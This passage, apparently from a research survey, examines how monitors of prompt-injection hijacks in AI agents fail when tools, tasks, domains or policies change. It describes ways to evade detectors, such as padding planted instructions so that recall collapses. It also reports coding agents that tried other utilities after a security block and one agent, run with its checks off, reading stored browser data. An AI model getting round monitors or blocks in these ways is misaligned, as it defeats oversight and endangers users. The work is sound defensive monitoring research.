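### Threshold failure without an untrained input

The step-embedding detector writes out each step as text and uses a pretrained encoder to turn the text into a vector. It has no special code for unknown tools, so a new tool name produces an ordinary vector. Its thresholds still failed in the held-out domains.

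In the medical, coding and web domains, harmless traces scored on average 5.2 to 7.4 logits higher than harmless training traces. The false positive rate rose from 0.1% on the standard test set to 4.6%, 4.9% and 10.6%. In banking and email, the detector missed attacks instead, with recall falling to 34.5% and 62.0% at a threshold meant to give 80%.

The encoder can represent the new text, but the small network that turns the vectors into a score was trained only on the other four domains, so its training didn't constrain the scores it gives to, for example, harmless medical traces. The shift was about as large as the sequence model's but caused far fewer false alarms, probably because the step-embedding detector separates harmful from harmless traces by a much wider margin. Its AUROC stayed above 0.9 in every domain, so the false alarms it did raise were mostly due to threshold failure.

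The other detectors also differed in how their thresholds failed. The combined regression flagged too many harmless traces in every held-out domain, with an FPR between 50% and 72%. The sequence model's threshold failed in every domain with every random seed (the arbitrary starting point for training), but whether it produced too many alerts or too few depended on the seed. Only the behaviour-only regression could keep its threshold in four of the five domains. An owner who adds tools therefore can't rely on a rise in alerts to show that a detector is failing.

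### How far these results carry over

Most of the behaviour-only regression's stability comes from the length of the tools' outputs, which makes that stability less reassuring. Removing the regression's two length features lowered its AUROC by 0.112 to 0.221 in the held-out domains. In AgentDrift, attacked traces tend to have shorter outputs, even in the steps before the attack, which suggests a quirk of the language model that wrote them. In AgentDojo, hijacked traces have somewhat longer outputs.

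An attacker can exploit such a feature. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the combined regression's recall fell from 77% to 3% and the sequence model's fell from 68% to zero. They did not test whether agents would still follow the longer instructions. A harmless change could have a similar effect. If the shop's new order tool returned a full customer history instead of a short summary, a detector trained on AgentDrift would tend to give lower scores to both honest and hijacked sessions.

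AgentDrift's domains share no tools, which is also an extreme case, since most owners replace only some of their tools. The masking experiment covers partial changes, but it hides tools at random and leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, whereas a real replacement may need different arguments or a different order of calls. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the reversal between the combined and behaviour-only regressions did not appear consistently.

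The algebra behind the constant applies to any linear detector that has a fixed list of tools and was trained without missing inputs. The size of the loss, and the coverage at which a simpler detector becomes better, depend on how much the tool names helped detection. The crossing point near 50% is a result about AgentDrift and shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

### A detector that blocks unfamiliar calls

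A detector can also block anything new outright. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, which is trained only on harmless sessions and checks each tool call before it takes effect. Praetor allows a call only if, in at least one training session, the agent called the same tool immediately after the same sequence of up to four tools.

Praetor also checks the arguments of each call. Numbers must lie within the range found in training, with a margin of 5%. Values from a fixed set of options must have occurred before, and free text must be close in meaning to earlier text. Praetor blocks a call that fails any of these checks. A call to a tool missing from the map always fails, however ordinary the rest of the session looks.

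Dang built the map from 400 harmless sessions of a customer-service agent with 15 tools and tested it on another 100. Two of those sessions failed because Praetor blocked a call they needed. When Dang replaced a randomly chosen 20% of the agent's tools, the share of harmless tasks that failed rose from 2% to 24%. An update with 350 new call sequences, each approved by a person, lowered the share to 3.8%. Dang estimates the approvals would take an analyst 8.75 hours, at 90 seconds per sequence.

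These figures count failed sessions, and a session can still succeed after a blocked call, so they may understate the false-positive rate as defined here. Praetor blocked 12 calls in the original 100 sessions but only two sessions failed, so up to 12% of harmless sessions could have had at least one alarm. The original 2% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 7.0%.

The effect of replacing tools depends heavily on which ones change. If the shop replaced read_ticket, which every session uses first, Praetor would block every session at its first step. Replacing a tool the agent uses once a month would cause hardly any trouble. A single figure for replacing a random 20% of tools is therefore a rough guide at best.

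The test also used only harmless traffic, so it did not measure how many attacks Praetor would miss after the tools changed, or whether the 350 approved sequences gave attackers new routes.

New tools can change what attacks look like, as AgentDrift accidentally illustrates. The language model that wrote its traces tended to write full hijacks in which the agent emailed information to an outsider, but the banking agent has no tool for sending messages. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's automatic check rejected 2,160 draft banking traces of full hijacks, about nine in ten of them because they called an email tool that the agent did not have. If the owner later gave the agent an email tool, this attack would become possible, but a detector trained on the remaining traces would have had no examples of a banking agent emailing data to an attacker.

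### Familiar tools used differently

Tool coverage misses some relevant changes. Suppose the shop keeps issue_refund but lets the agent make several partial refunds on one order. Every tool is familiar, so coverage stays at 100%, but the number of refunds per session rises above any level in the training data.

Suppose the detector with normally distributed scores from the previous section adds 0.5 to the score for each refund after the first. An honest session with four partial refunds then scores 1.5 higher than one with a single refund. At the threshold of 2.33, the chance of a false alarm rises from 1% to 20%. The detector has a trained weight for refunds, but that weight comes from sessions in which repeated refunds were unusual.

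Detectors that model the order of calls can fail in the same way. Dang gives the example of an agent that always reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. If planted text makes the agent skip the summary and email an attacker, Praetor blocks the email because the agent has never sent one directly after reading a ticket. It would also block the email if the owner had decided to drop the summary step.

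Praetor's false alarms on unchanged tools were of this kind. About two thirds of the 12 blocked calls belonged to rare sequences, and the rest had slightly unusual arguments. When Dang expanded the collection of sessions from 500 to 5,000, the share of harmless tasks that failed dropped to 0.2%. Much of the behaviour that looked new had therefore just been missing from the smaller collection. An owner who sees alarms soon after installing a detector may have the same problem, even if nothing has changed.

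Modelling the order of calls more strictly can stop more attacks, but it can also make more harmless tasks fail. With a memory of three previous calls, Praetor stopped every attack in a set that Dang had built from individually valid steps, whereas 45% of them succeeded when the memory was two calls. Extending the memory to five calls raised the failure rate of harmless tasks from 2.0% to 7.1%, because the detector then had too few examples of many legitimate sequences.

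Tolerating different wording also lets some attacks through. Rephrasing up to half of the harmless test sessions raised the failure rate to no more than 4.2%, but the same tolerance let through 18% of malicious arguments in which Dang had replaced words with synonyms. Dang's remedy is to require exact matches for sensitive arguments, such as file paths, but this also makes the detector stricter about harmless changes.

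Agents with more varied work need a more permissive map, and more of the attacks on them succeeded in Dang's tests. The success rate was 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent, compared with 2.2% across three agents with structured tasks. Praetor is best suited to agents that do the same few things in the same way, and their owners would still have to update it whenever their agents' behaviour changed.

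### Coding agents and rules written for attackers

Evidence from real deployments comes from a neighbouring field, computer security. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports seven days of data from June 2026, collected by the company's software on customers' Windows computers. The software monitors programs and commands but has no access to a trace in the sense used here, and human experts wrote its rules to catch intruders. The change was that coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex had started to use ordinary Windows tools.

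Some rules block an action, while others only record it. Among the blocking rules that agents triggered, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% and rules about running suspicious code for 28.8%. Among the rules that only record, the largest groups concerned evading detection (38.5%) and communicating with an attacker's server (34.0%). Sophos counted affected machines rather than individual alerts, so one agent that triggered many alerts could not dominate the figures.

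The most common credential rule is triggered when a program decrypts login data stored by a web browser. Sophos traced examples to an add-on that lets coding agents operate a browser. The company considers the activity almost certainly harmless in that context, but an intruder stealing passwords would perform the same operation. Another rule, more than five years old, detects a style of formatting that attackers have used to disguise commands. Coding agents now format commands similarly, so Sophos has tightened the rule to reduce false alarms.

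In a third example, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python website with a Windows utility that attackers often misuse for downloads. When the software blocked it, the agent tried variations of the command and then a second utility, which the software also blocked. Sophos says that changing methods after a failure used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple malicious script. A coding agent does this routinely to finish its task. A trace detector that treated repeated attempts with different tools as suspicious would have the same problem.

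The percentages are shares of rule hits, not false-positive rates, and Sophos does not report the number of harmless agent sessions. A tactic could account for 56.2% of the hits even if only one session in 10,000 triggered any rule. Sophos calls the data a first, short extract and says the shift is not yet large. A single week of data can't establish a trend, although the company considers this one clear.

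Sophos did not establish that every hit was a false alarm. In one case, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not confirm why. In another, someone had started Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, and it closed browser processes and ran a script that read stored browser data. Sophos argues that some rules should still block such actions when an agent performs them for an honest user, because the actions are risky whoever carries them out. Whether such an alert is an error depends on what the machine's owner allows agents to do.

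## New task types and domains

The shop's agent may be able to handle warranty claims, a new type of task, with the tools it already uses to read tickets, look up orders and issue refunds. A detector trained on refund sessions may still work on these claims if it learned what hijacked sessions have in common, but it may fail if it learned only what distinguished hijacked from harmless refunds in its training data.

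### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that separates the classes in one dataset but has nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. Suppose the shop's developers collect harmless sessions from real customers and stage the hijacked ones on a test system, where every order number starts with 9. A detector that flags order numbers starting with 9 would classify every session correctly in any random test set drawn from this collection. But it would miss attacks on real orders, whose numbers start with other digits.

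Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured a shortcut of this kind in AgentDrift. Each trace belongs to an invented "world" with a named user, a company and a list of contacts. In four of the five domains, most worlds appear in only one category of trace. A predictor that ignored the agent's actions and returned the most common category for that world in the training data was right on 86.1% of test traces, compared with 55.8% for calling every trace harmless. In the email domain, where all categories share the same 47 worlds, the predictor was right on only 47.7% of traces.

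The existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that a given detector uses it. Abbasi and colleagues re-split AgentDrift at random five times, each time keeping any world from appearing in both training and test data, and no detector's AUROC clearly fell. Anonymising the names in the text changed the word-based detector's AUROC by at most 0.001, but this result is only mildly reassuring because that detector had plenty of other cues.

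### Unseen tasks

Using the same tasks in training and test data can also create a shortcut. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured its effect on RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, file management and databases. The data contain 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which the attacker altered a tool's inputs, its outputs or, in most cases, both.

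Zavrak's detector represents a session as a graph in which each tool call is a node. Links connect consecutive calls, and also connect a call to any later call that uses its output. A neural network classifies the whole graph. One version receives only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments (a number computed from them that is the same whenever they are the same). Another version receives vectors that represent the text of the arguments and responses.

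Zavrak tested both versions on a random split of the sessions and on a task-disjoint split, which keeps all sessions of a task in the same set. About 70% of the tasks went into training, 10% into validation and 20% into testing.

| Input | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The random split inflated the metadata version's AUROC by almost 26 points. Zavrak's explanation is that different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can learn each task's typical tool pattern instead of a general sign of attack. This helps on a random test set, which contains the same tasks, but not on a new task. The metadata version has little other signal to use, because most attacks in RAS-Eval change the text that passes through the tools rather than the choice of tools.

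The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the test set holds only about 16 tasks and the AUROC of 0.640 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106. The result for text is steadier. All four neural networks that Zavrak tried reached at least 0.89 on unseen tasks, and an ensemble of decision trees using averages and maximums of the same text vectors reached 0.975.

However, a task-disjoint split removes only one shortcut. The harmless sessions in RAS-Eval come from eight language models, while all the attacks target GLM-4-Flash, so a detector could learn to recognise that model's writing instead of the attacks. Zavrak showed that the metadata do not identify the model, but could not rule out that the text does, because there were too few harmless GLM-4-Flash sessions for a test on that model alone.

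Abbasi and colleagues found no such loss on AgentDrift. On 35 unseen tasks, the combined regression's AUROC rose by 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to +0.049), and the sequence model's fell by 0.020 (−0.054 to +0.008). Neither change is distinguishable from zero. Even a regression using only tool counts did about as well on unseen tasks (0.788) as on the standard test set (0.777).

Both findings can be true, because a new task means something different in each benchmark. All tasks in an AgentDrift domain draw on the same pool of tools, so tool coverage stays at 100% and a tool's name reveals little about the task. In RAS-Eval, a new task uses a different mix of tools. Zavrak's metadata also include the hash of the arguments, which doesn't help when the arguments are new. It is unknown how much each difference contributes.

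If the shop's agent handles warranty claims with its existing tools, its situation is closer to AgentDrift's. If it needs to book couriers and query a parts catalogue, a detector that relies on tool names is at greater risk. AgentDrift may understate the problem even when the tools stay the same. One language model wrote all its traces, which have 3 to 11 steps, so its unseen tasks may resemble the familiar ones more than a long warranty claim resembles a simple refund. The results also measure how well detectors rank traces, so the shop might still have to move its threshold.

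*DriftNet* reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.983 on AgentDrift's unseen tasks. But the lookup by world still classified 86.9% of the same traces correctly, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common class. Pinjari and Saint-Germain accept that part of DriftNet's score could come from this regularity. They argue that it can't explain how the detector located the exact step where the attack entered in 98.7% of attacked traces, since the world is the same at every step. They make no claim about traces from other generators or from real agents.

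### A new domain for a detector of execution errors

A new domain usually changes more than a new task does. Liu and colleagues trained TrajAD, their detector of execution errors, on reasoning, mathematics, coding and web navigation, then tested it on embodied AI, in which an agent performs physical actions such as cleaning an object. They compared it with a version trained on all five domains and with the original Qwen3-4B model, which had not been trained to detect these errors.

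| Model | Detection (macro-F1) on embodied AI | Error located correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five domains | 83.8% | 52.5% |
| Trained without embodied AI | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Original Qwen3-4B | 70.9% | 11.5% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous traces. To locate an error correctly, the model had to give the right step number and a roughly matching description of the error. Detection was only slightly worse in the new domain, but localisation was much worse. Users of such a detector could still rely on its alerts but would more often have to search for the faulty step by hand.

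The 0.7-point difference in detection is too small to interpret. In another of the paper's tests, increasing the training set from 50,000 to 60,000 traces lowered macro-F1 by 3.5 points, so the amount and mix of training data affect results by more than 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues also held out only one of the five domains.

The test provides little evidence about how well detectors would catch attacks in a new domain. Liu and colleagues created the anomalies in every domain by the same method, so the held-out domain had unfamiliar actions but familiar kinds of error. A pointless loop looks much the same in a kitchen as in a web browser, but whether an email serves the user or an attacker depends on what the user asked for. A detector of hijacked sessions may therefore transfer less well to a new domain than a detector of loops.

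### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors of hijacked sessions under a much larger change. They trained the detectors on AgentDrift's synthetic traces and tested them on AgentDojo's recorded runs, where tool coverage was only 7.5%. They also trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
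|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined regression | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding detector | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-based detector | 0.520 | 0.996 |

No detector from AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo's traces better than chance. At its old threshold, the combined regression flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so an alert gave no information about whether an attack had occurred.

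A detector may score near chance on new data because it learned something that holds only in its training data, or because its features cannot separate the classes in the new data. The within-target control in the right-hand column helps to distinguish these explanations. For this control, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four fifths of the AgentDojo data and tested them on the rest, keeping all sessions with the same user task on the same side of the split. If a detector does well in this test, its features are informative on AgentDojo, and its near-chance result is due to the earlier training.

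The sequence model, the step-embedding detector and the word-based detector passed the control, so Abbasi and colleagues classify their results as failures of transfer. The behaviour-only regression fell short of the required AUROC of 0.80, so its features are weak on AgentDojo to begin with. The combined regression missed that level by 0.003, but passed when 65 harmless sessions were excluded because the user openly asked for something that AgentDojo otherwise uses as an attacker's goal. Whether its result counts as a failure of transfer therefore depends on which sessions are treated as ordinary harmless work.

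The control is also easier than it looks, because AgentDojo has only 30 attacker goals and the same goals occur in training and testing. When Abbasi and colleagues split the sessions so that no goal occurred in both, the behaviour-only regression, the combined regression and the sequence model scored only 0.645 to 0.719, which suggests that they had partly learned to recognise particular goals. The word-based detector still scored 0.987.

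### Cues that do not carry over

The word-based detector is the clearest case of shortcut learning here, since it was nearly perfect on the benchmark it was trained on but useless on the other. On AgentDrift, its strongest sign of a harmless session was the text "2026", which appeared in 74.2% of ordinary harmless training traces and only 4.6% of hijacked ones. The date has no bearing on whether an agent was hijacked, and its frequency differed because the language model that wrote AgentDrift followed a different template for each category of trace.

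Other templates are just as arbitrary. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found $5,000 in 75.3% of the hard negatives, the harmless traces meant to resemble attacks. A detector could learn that $5,000 indicates a harmless session. That rule would lower its FPR on AgentDrift but would be meaningless at the shop.

AgentDojo has a different shortcut, because its attacks reuse fixed pieces of text. Abbasi and colleagues found at least one of five such strings in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless sessions. A rule that only checks for these strings has an AUROC of 0.998. But the strings also occur in 94.7% of sessions where the attack failed, so the rule mostly detects whether an instruction was planted rather than whether the agent obeyed it.

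Tool output length can mislead even a detector that uses no text, because shorter outputs suggest a hijack on AgentDrift and longer ones suggest a hijack on AgentDojo. Length has the largest weight in the behaviour-only regression trained on AgentDrift. Ranking AgentDojo's sessions by mean output length, with longer outputs counted as more suspicious, gives an AUROC of 0.558. A detector that used only the opposite rule, learned from AgentDrift, would score 0.442, which is worse than chance.

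These cues make the failure plausible, but the experiment cannot show which difference between the benchmarks caused it, because the tools, tasks, attacks, origin of the traces and meaning of the label all changed at once. AgentDrift counts a session as hijacked if any step serves the attacker, while AgentDojo usually requires the attacker to achieve their goal. For 101 AgentDojo sessions with attacks meant to stop the agent from working, the label depends only on whether the agent failed to complete the user's task.

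New tools alone probably don't explain the text-based detectors' poor results on AgentDojo, because these detectors still ranked traces well in AgentDrift's held-out domains, where every tool was new. Those domains kept the same generator and style of attack, whereas AgentDojo changed both. The mix of language models in AgentDojo is not a good explanation either. GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the hijacked sessions, but reweighting those sessions to match the mix of models behind the harmless ones moved the combined regression's AUROC only to 0.486.

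The choice of harmless sessions has a larger effect. When Abbasi and colleagues added 4,987 failed attacks to the harmless class, the transferred detectors' AUROC rose to between 0.572 and 0.645. This happened because the detectors scored failed attacks lower than ordinary harmless runs, not because they got better at separating hijacks from ordinary work. The experiment also tests transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks, with few harmless sessions from AgentDojo.

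### The untrained monitor

AlignmentCheck did far better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 running on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The monitor was not trained on either benchmark and does not receive tool outputs, so it could not use their length or the attack strings they contain. It checks whether each action serves the user's request, which is closer to the definition of a hijack than a date or text length is.

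That may be why AlignmentCheck worked on both benchmarks, but Abbasi and colleagues note that their study design cannot prove this. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. If so, AgentDojo was not really new to the monitor, and the result there may be optimistic. AlignmentCheck also receives the user's request, which none of the trained detectors did. This could explain some of its advantage, in which case a trained detector that also received the request might transfer better.

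Trained detectors sometimes outperform an untrained monitor. On AgentDrift's standard test set, every trained detector except the behaviour-only regression ranked traces better than AlignmentCheck did. The word-based and step-embedding detectors also outperformed AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo after being trained on it, although shortcuts probably inflated their scores. The untrained monitor has an advantage where the owner has no labelled sessions, but even there, most of its alerts can be false despite a good ranking if attacks are rare.

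### Prompt classifiers and training on many sources

A detector trained on a single benchmark can easily learn that benchmark's peculiarities. Classifiers of malicious prompts offer a comparison, because researchers often train them on many datasets at once. The evidence is indirect, because these classifiers judge a single input to a language model rather than the record of a session.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The study combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin first ran ordinary cross-validation, in which the training and test sets contain prompts from the same datasets. In a stricter test, Fomin held out each dataset in turn, trained a classifier on the other 17 and tested it on the one held out.

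With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Individual results varied widely around the average. On a held-out set of instructions planted in tool outputs, the classifier caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B.

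Shortcuts were available because six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to know the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, but Fomin does not claim that shortcuts caused the loss. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Five datasets with substantial shares of both classes also showed a gap, averaging 12.5 points.

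Part of the loss may be a threshold failure. Fomin pooled the scores from all held-out datasets before calculating AUROC, and pooling can lower AUROC in the same way as mixing refunds with warranty claims did in the earlier example. Fomin also found that the best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets, which fits this explanation.

Abbasi and colleagues found larger gaps, of 26 to 48 points, between detectors trained within AgentDojo and detectors transferred from AgentDrift. Broader training data may have helped Fomin's classifiers, but the move between agent benchmarks also changed more at once, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show how much the broader data helped.

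Adding sources can also introduce new shortcuts. Zavrak combined RAS-Eval with a second benchmark, ATBench, and with 832 sessions, all harmless, from a third source. A detector trained and tested on random parts of this mixture had an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.917 on RAS-Eval's unseen tasks and 0.762 on ATBench. Zavrak cautions that the detector may partly have recognised where the sessions came from. A developer who pools sessions from several agents can reduce this risk by including both harmful and harmless sessions from each agent, but Fomin's results on mixed datasets suggest that the detector would still perform worse on a new source.

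## Changed policies

If the shop later raises its refund limit again, from £100 to £500, an unapproved £300 refund that used to break the rules becomes ordinary work, though its trace is identical. A new rule changes the correct label of familiar traces, unlike new tools and tasks, which give a detector unfamiliar ones.

A hypothetical set of 10,000 sessions illustrates the effect on alerts. Only breaches of the refund limit count as harmful. The agent pays an unapproved refund of between £100 and £500 in 80 sessions and one of more than £500 in another 20. In this example, the detector flags 90% of the sessions that break the rule it learned and 1% of all others.

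| Limit when the shop fitted the detector | Limit now | Alerts (approx.) | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £100 | 189 | 90% | 1.0% | 48% |
| £100 | £500 | 189 | 90% | 1.7% | 10% |
| £500 | £500 | 118 | 90% | 1.0% | 15% |
| £500 | £100 | 118 | 19% | 1.0% | 16% |

When the refund limit rises, the detector keeps flagging £300 refunds, and 72 alerts that were correct under the old limit become false alarms. When the limit falls from £500 to £100, 80 sessions that used to be normal become violations, and the detector misses 79 of them, although its precision rises slightly.

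Moving the threshold helps only if the score increases with the size of the refund. Under the £100 limit, unapproved refunds of £300 and £600 had the same label, so a classifier trained on those labels was not trained to score them differently. If their scores are equal, no threshold can separate them.

### Why unlabelled traces cannot reveal the change

The number of alerts is the same before and after the rule change in both halves of the table. Anything else the shop could calculate from unlabelled traces would also stay the same if the change is pure concept shift, meaning P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not.

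Let a test be any procedure that takes n unlabelled traces and either reports a rule change or doesn't. If the traces are independent, the probability of drawing a particular sample is

P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ)

The labels do not appear in this expression, and P(x) is the same under both rules, so the sample has the same distribution whether or not the rule has changed. The test's result depends only on the sample, and therefore

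Pr(test reports a change | rule changed) = Pr(test reports a change | rule unchanged)

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has a 5% chance of detecting a real change, however many traces it receives. Adding the detector's scores doesn't help, because the detector calculates them from the same traces.

The missing information has to come from labels or from the text of the rule. Labels help only if the people who assign them apply the new rule and check the relevant sessions. After the limit rises, 72 of the 189 alerts are newly harmless, so a reviewer checking alerts would soon notice. After it falls, reviewers would have to check unflagged sessions to find the 79 missed violations, which make up about one in 125 of the roughly 9,900 unflagged sessions. Using the rule text takes much less work, provided that whoever changes the rule tells whoever runs the detector.

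The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour stays the same, which is rarely true for long. Once the agent's instructions contain the £500 limit, it will stop asking for approval of £300 refunds. A test on unlabelled traces could then detect the extra refunds, though not what caused them.

A tighter limit also changes the agent's behaviour. An agent that obeys it stops paying £300 refunds without approval, which removes most of the violations that the old detector would miss. The rest come from sessions in which the agent ignores the new limit or never received it, and those traces look just like traces that were normal under the old limit.

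### Policies in the detector and policies supplied as text

Most of the trained detectors described so far have the policy built in. A classifier learns it from the training labels and stores it in its weights. Dang's Praetor, which blocks unfamiliar calls, stores it as the range of amounts found in harmless sessions. If the shop had trained Praetor under a £100 limit and then raised the limit enough to permit a £300 refund, Praetor would still block that refund. It would still let the refund through if the shop had trained it under a £500 limit and then lowered the limit below £300.

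Other monitors receive the policy as text along with each trace. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents. The policy is a list of rules in ordinary language, each with an identifier. The monitor receives the policy as a trusted instruction and the trace as untrusted material, so that a sentence planted in a tool's output does not count as a rule. The monitor then writes a short analysis and lists the identifiers of any violated rules.

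For a monitor that takes the policy as part of its input, a new limit is covariate shift. The owner can change the rule without retraining the monitor, but the monitor may then have to apply rules unlike those it was trained on.

To teach this, Feng and colleagues kept some traces fixed while editing the permissions, thresholds or exceptions in the policy. In other examples, they kept the policy fixed and changed the agent's actions. *SingGuard* (2026) describes similar training for content moderation, where developers add an exemption to a rule or narrow its scope, then relabel the same content. A model that ignores the policy cannot get both versions right when the label changes.

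A monitor that reads the policy can still lack the information it needs to identify violations. Feng and colleagues point out that a failed tool call can violate a ban on attempting an operation but not a ban on completing it. If the shop's policy only forbids "refunds above £100", it is unclear whether two £80 refunds on one order violate it. A manager's approval by phone would not appear in the trace.

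Some designs add a second check to catch misapplied rules. The monitor in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) must quote the relevant clause for each suspected violation, and a program confirms that the quote appears in the input. The same model then reviews the finding and rejects it if, for example, the instruction was optional or did not apply to that agent.

### Tests on unfamiliar policies

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a benchmark in which no rule occurs in both the training and test data. It contains chatbot conversations, not agent traces. The test set has 543 conversations, and its policies have a median of ten rules, compared with four in training. DynaGuard-8B, trained on DynaBench and general safety data, had an F1 score of 73.1%. LlamaGuard3, a safety classifier built around fixed harm categories, scored 13.1% even though it was given the policy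 as a custom category.

General safety training improved rule-following only slightly in these tests. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 26.7% before training, 33.3% after training on safety data and 75.4% after training on DynaBench. Qwen3 also became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. DynaBench also includes cases that require exact counting or several logical steps, such as a rule to transfer a customer only after they have said "representative" four times.

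*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents PolicyGuardBench, which combines 733 traces of a web agent with 2,195 policies, most of them a single rule, to make 59,997 trace-policy pairs. PolicyGuard-4B, a model trained on these pairs, correctly classified 90.1% of the test pairs. None of the seven general safety classifiers exceeded 58%, roughly the score for calling every pair compliant.

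The ordinary test set contains no traces from training, but it can contain the same policies. A stricter test holds out a whole website domain and the policies written for it. Average accuracy was 90.8% on held-out domains and 93.3% on familiar ones. The loss is small, but GPT-4o drafted the policies for every domain in the same way, so the new policies may resemble the old ones more than a real owner's would.

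Most of PolicyGuard-4B's errors were missed violations. These often involved conditional rules, or limits that the agent exceeded only over several actions combined, such as a budget for a whole shopping trip. People who rechecked 287 pairs agreed with only 89.8% of the labels, which limits how precisely such tests can rank models.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also label text according to a supplied policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. These scores look low partly because the scoring is strict. If there were ten policies and errors were independent,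 for instance, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy.

Feng and colleagues tested several monitors on DynaBench and their own benchmark, AdaptiveSafety, which has 1,000 test cases, 883 of them agent traces. Its policies contain up to 100 rules. About half the cases in each benchmark are violations.

| Monitor | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
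| AdaGuard-8B (trained on AdaptiveSafety) | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B (trained on DynaBench and safety data) | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (not trained on either for this comparison) | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard-8B outperforms GPT-5.2 by 13 points on its developers' benchmark but trails it by 6 points on the other. So a monitor that accepts any policy as text can still depend on the policies and cases it was trained on. DynaGuard's low score on AdaptiveSafety also reflects a change from conversations to agent traces, and the table doesn't show how much of the effect comes from that and how much from the change in policies.

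Accuracy also hides a large difference in false alarms. On AdaptiveSafety, GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% of violations and AdaGuard-8B caught 82.2%. Their precision figures imply that GPT-5.2 also flagged about 42% of compliant cases, while AdaGuard-8B flagged only about 3%. Where violations are rare, GPT-5.2 would overwhelm the owner with false alarms. Long policies alone did not make AdaGuard-8B unreliable, since it judged 88.4% of cases with 51 to 100 rules correctly.

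### Changing the rule and keeping the case

A monitor can do well on unfamiliar policies without using them much if violations tend to be recognisable from their wording. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier using only word frequencies, with no access to the policy, had an AUROC of 0.982 on DynaBench. A better test is to change the rule, leave everything else alone and check whether the monitor's verdict changes.

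*LPG* (2026) reports a test of this kind in which the researchers deleted only the rules that a case violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, despite its good results on DynaBench. If a real owner dropped a rule, the cases where the verdict didn't change would be false alarms. Removing the whole policy lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 20 points, so they did make some use of it.

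Sadhu and colleagues went further by crossing two rules with two scenarios. One rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them for at least 90 days. Records kept for 400 days break the first rule, and records deleted after 30 days break the second. Each rule and each scenario is labelled compliant as often as violating, so a detector has to consider the rule and the scenario together to do better than chance.

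On 800 such cases, the general safety classifiers had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52, and the policy-reading monitor from *LPG* reached 0.535. In a separate test, the monitor changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when a permissive rule replaced the violated one, even though it usually cited the correct clause. A language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer at once and 0.849 when it could reason step by step, though the second score comes from only 40 of the 200 sets of four cases. All of these cases are short texts, and agent traces may be easier or harder.

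In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) varied the policy while holding agent traces fixed. They gave five language models 200 traces under a strict policy and again under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of those changes went from unsafe to safe. Untrained monitors clearly respond to the policy text. But a monitor that became more tolerant of everything would produce the same pattern, so the direction of the changes doesn't show that the right verdicts changed.

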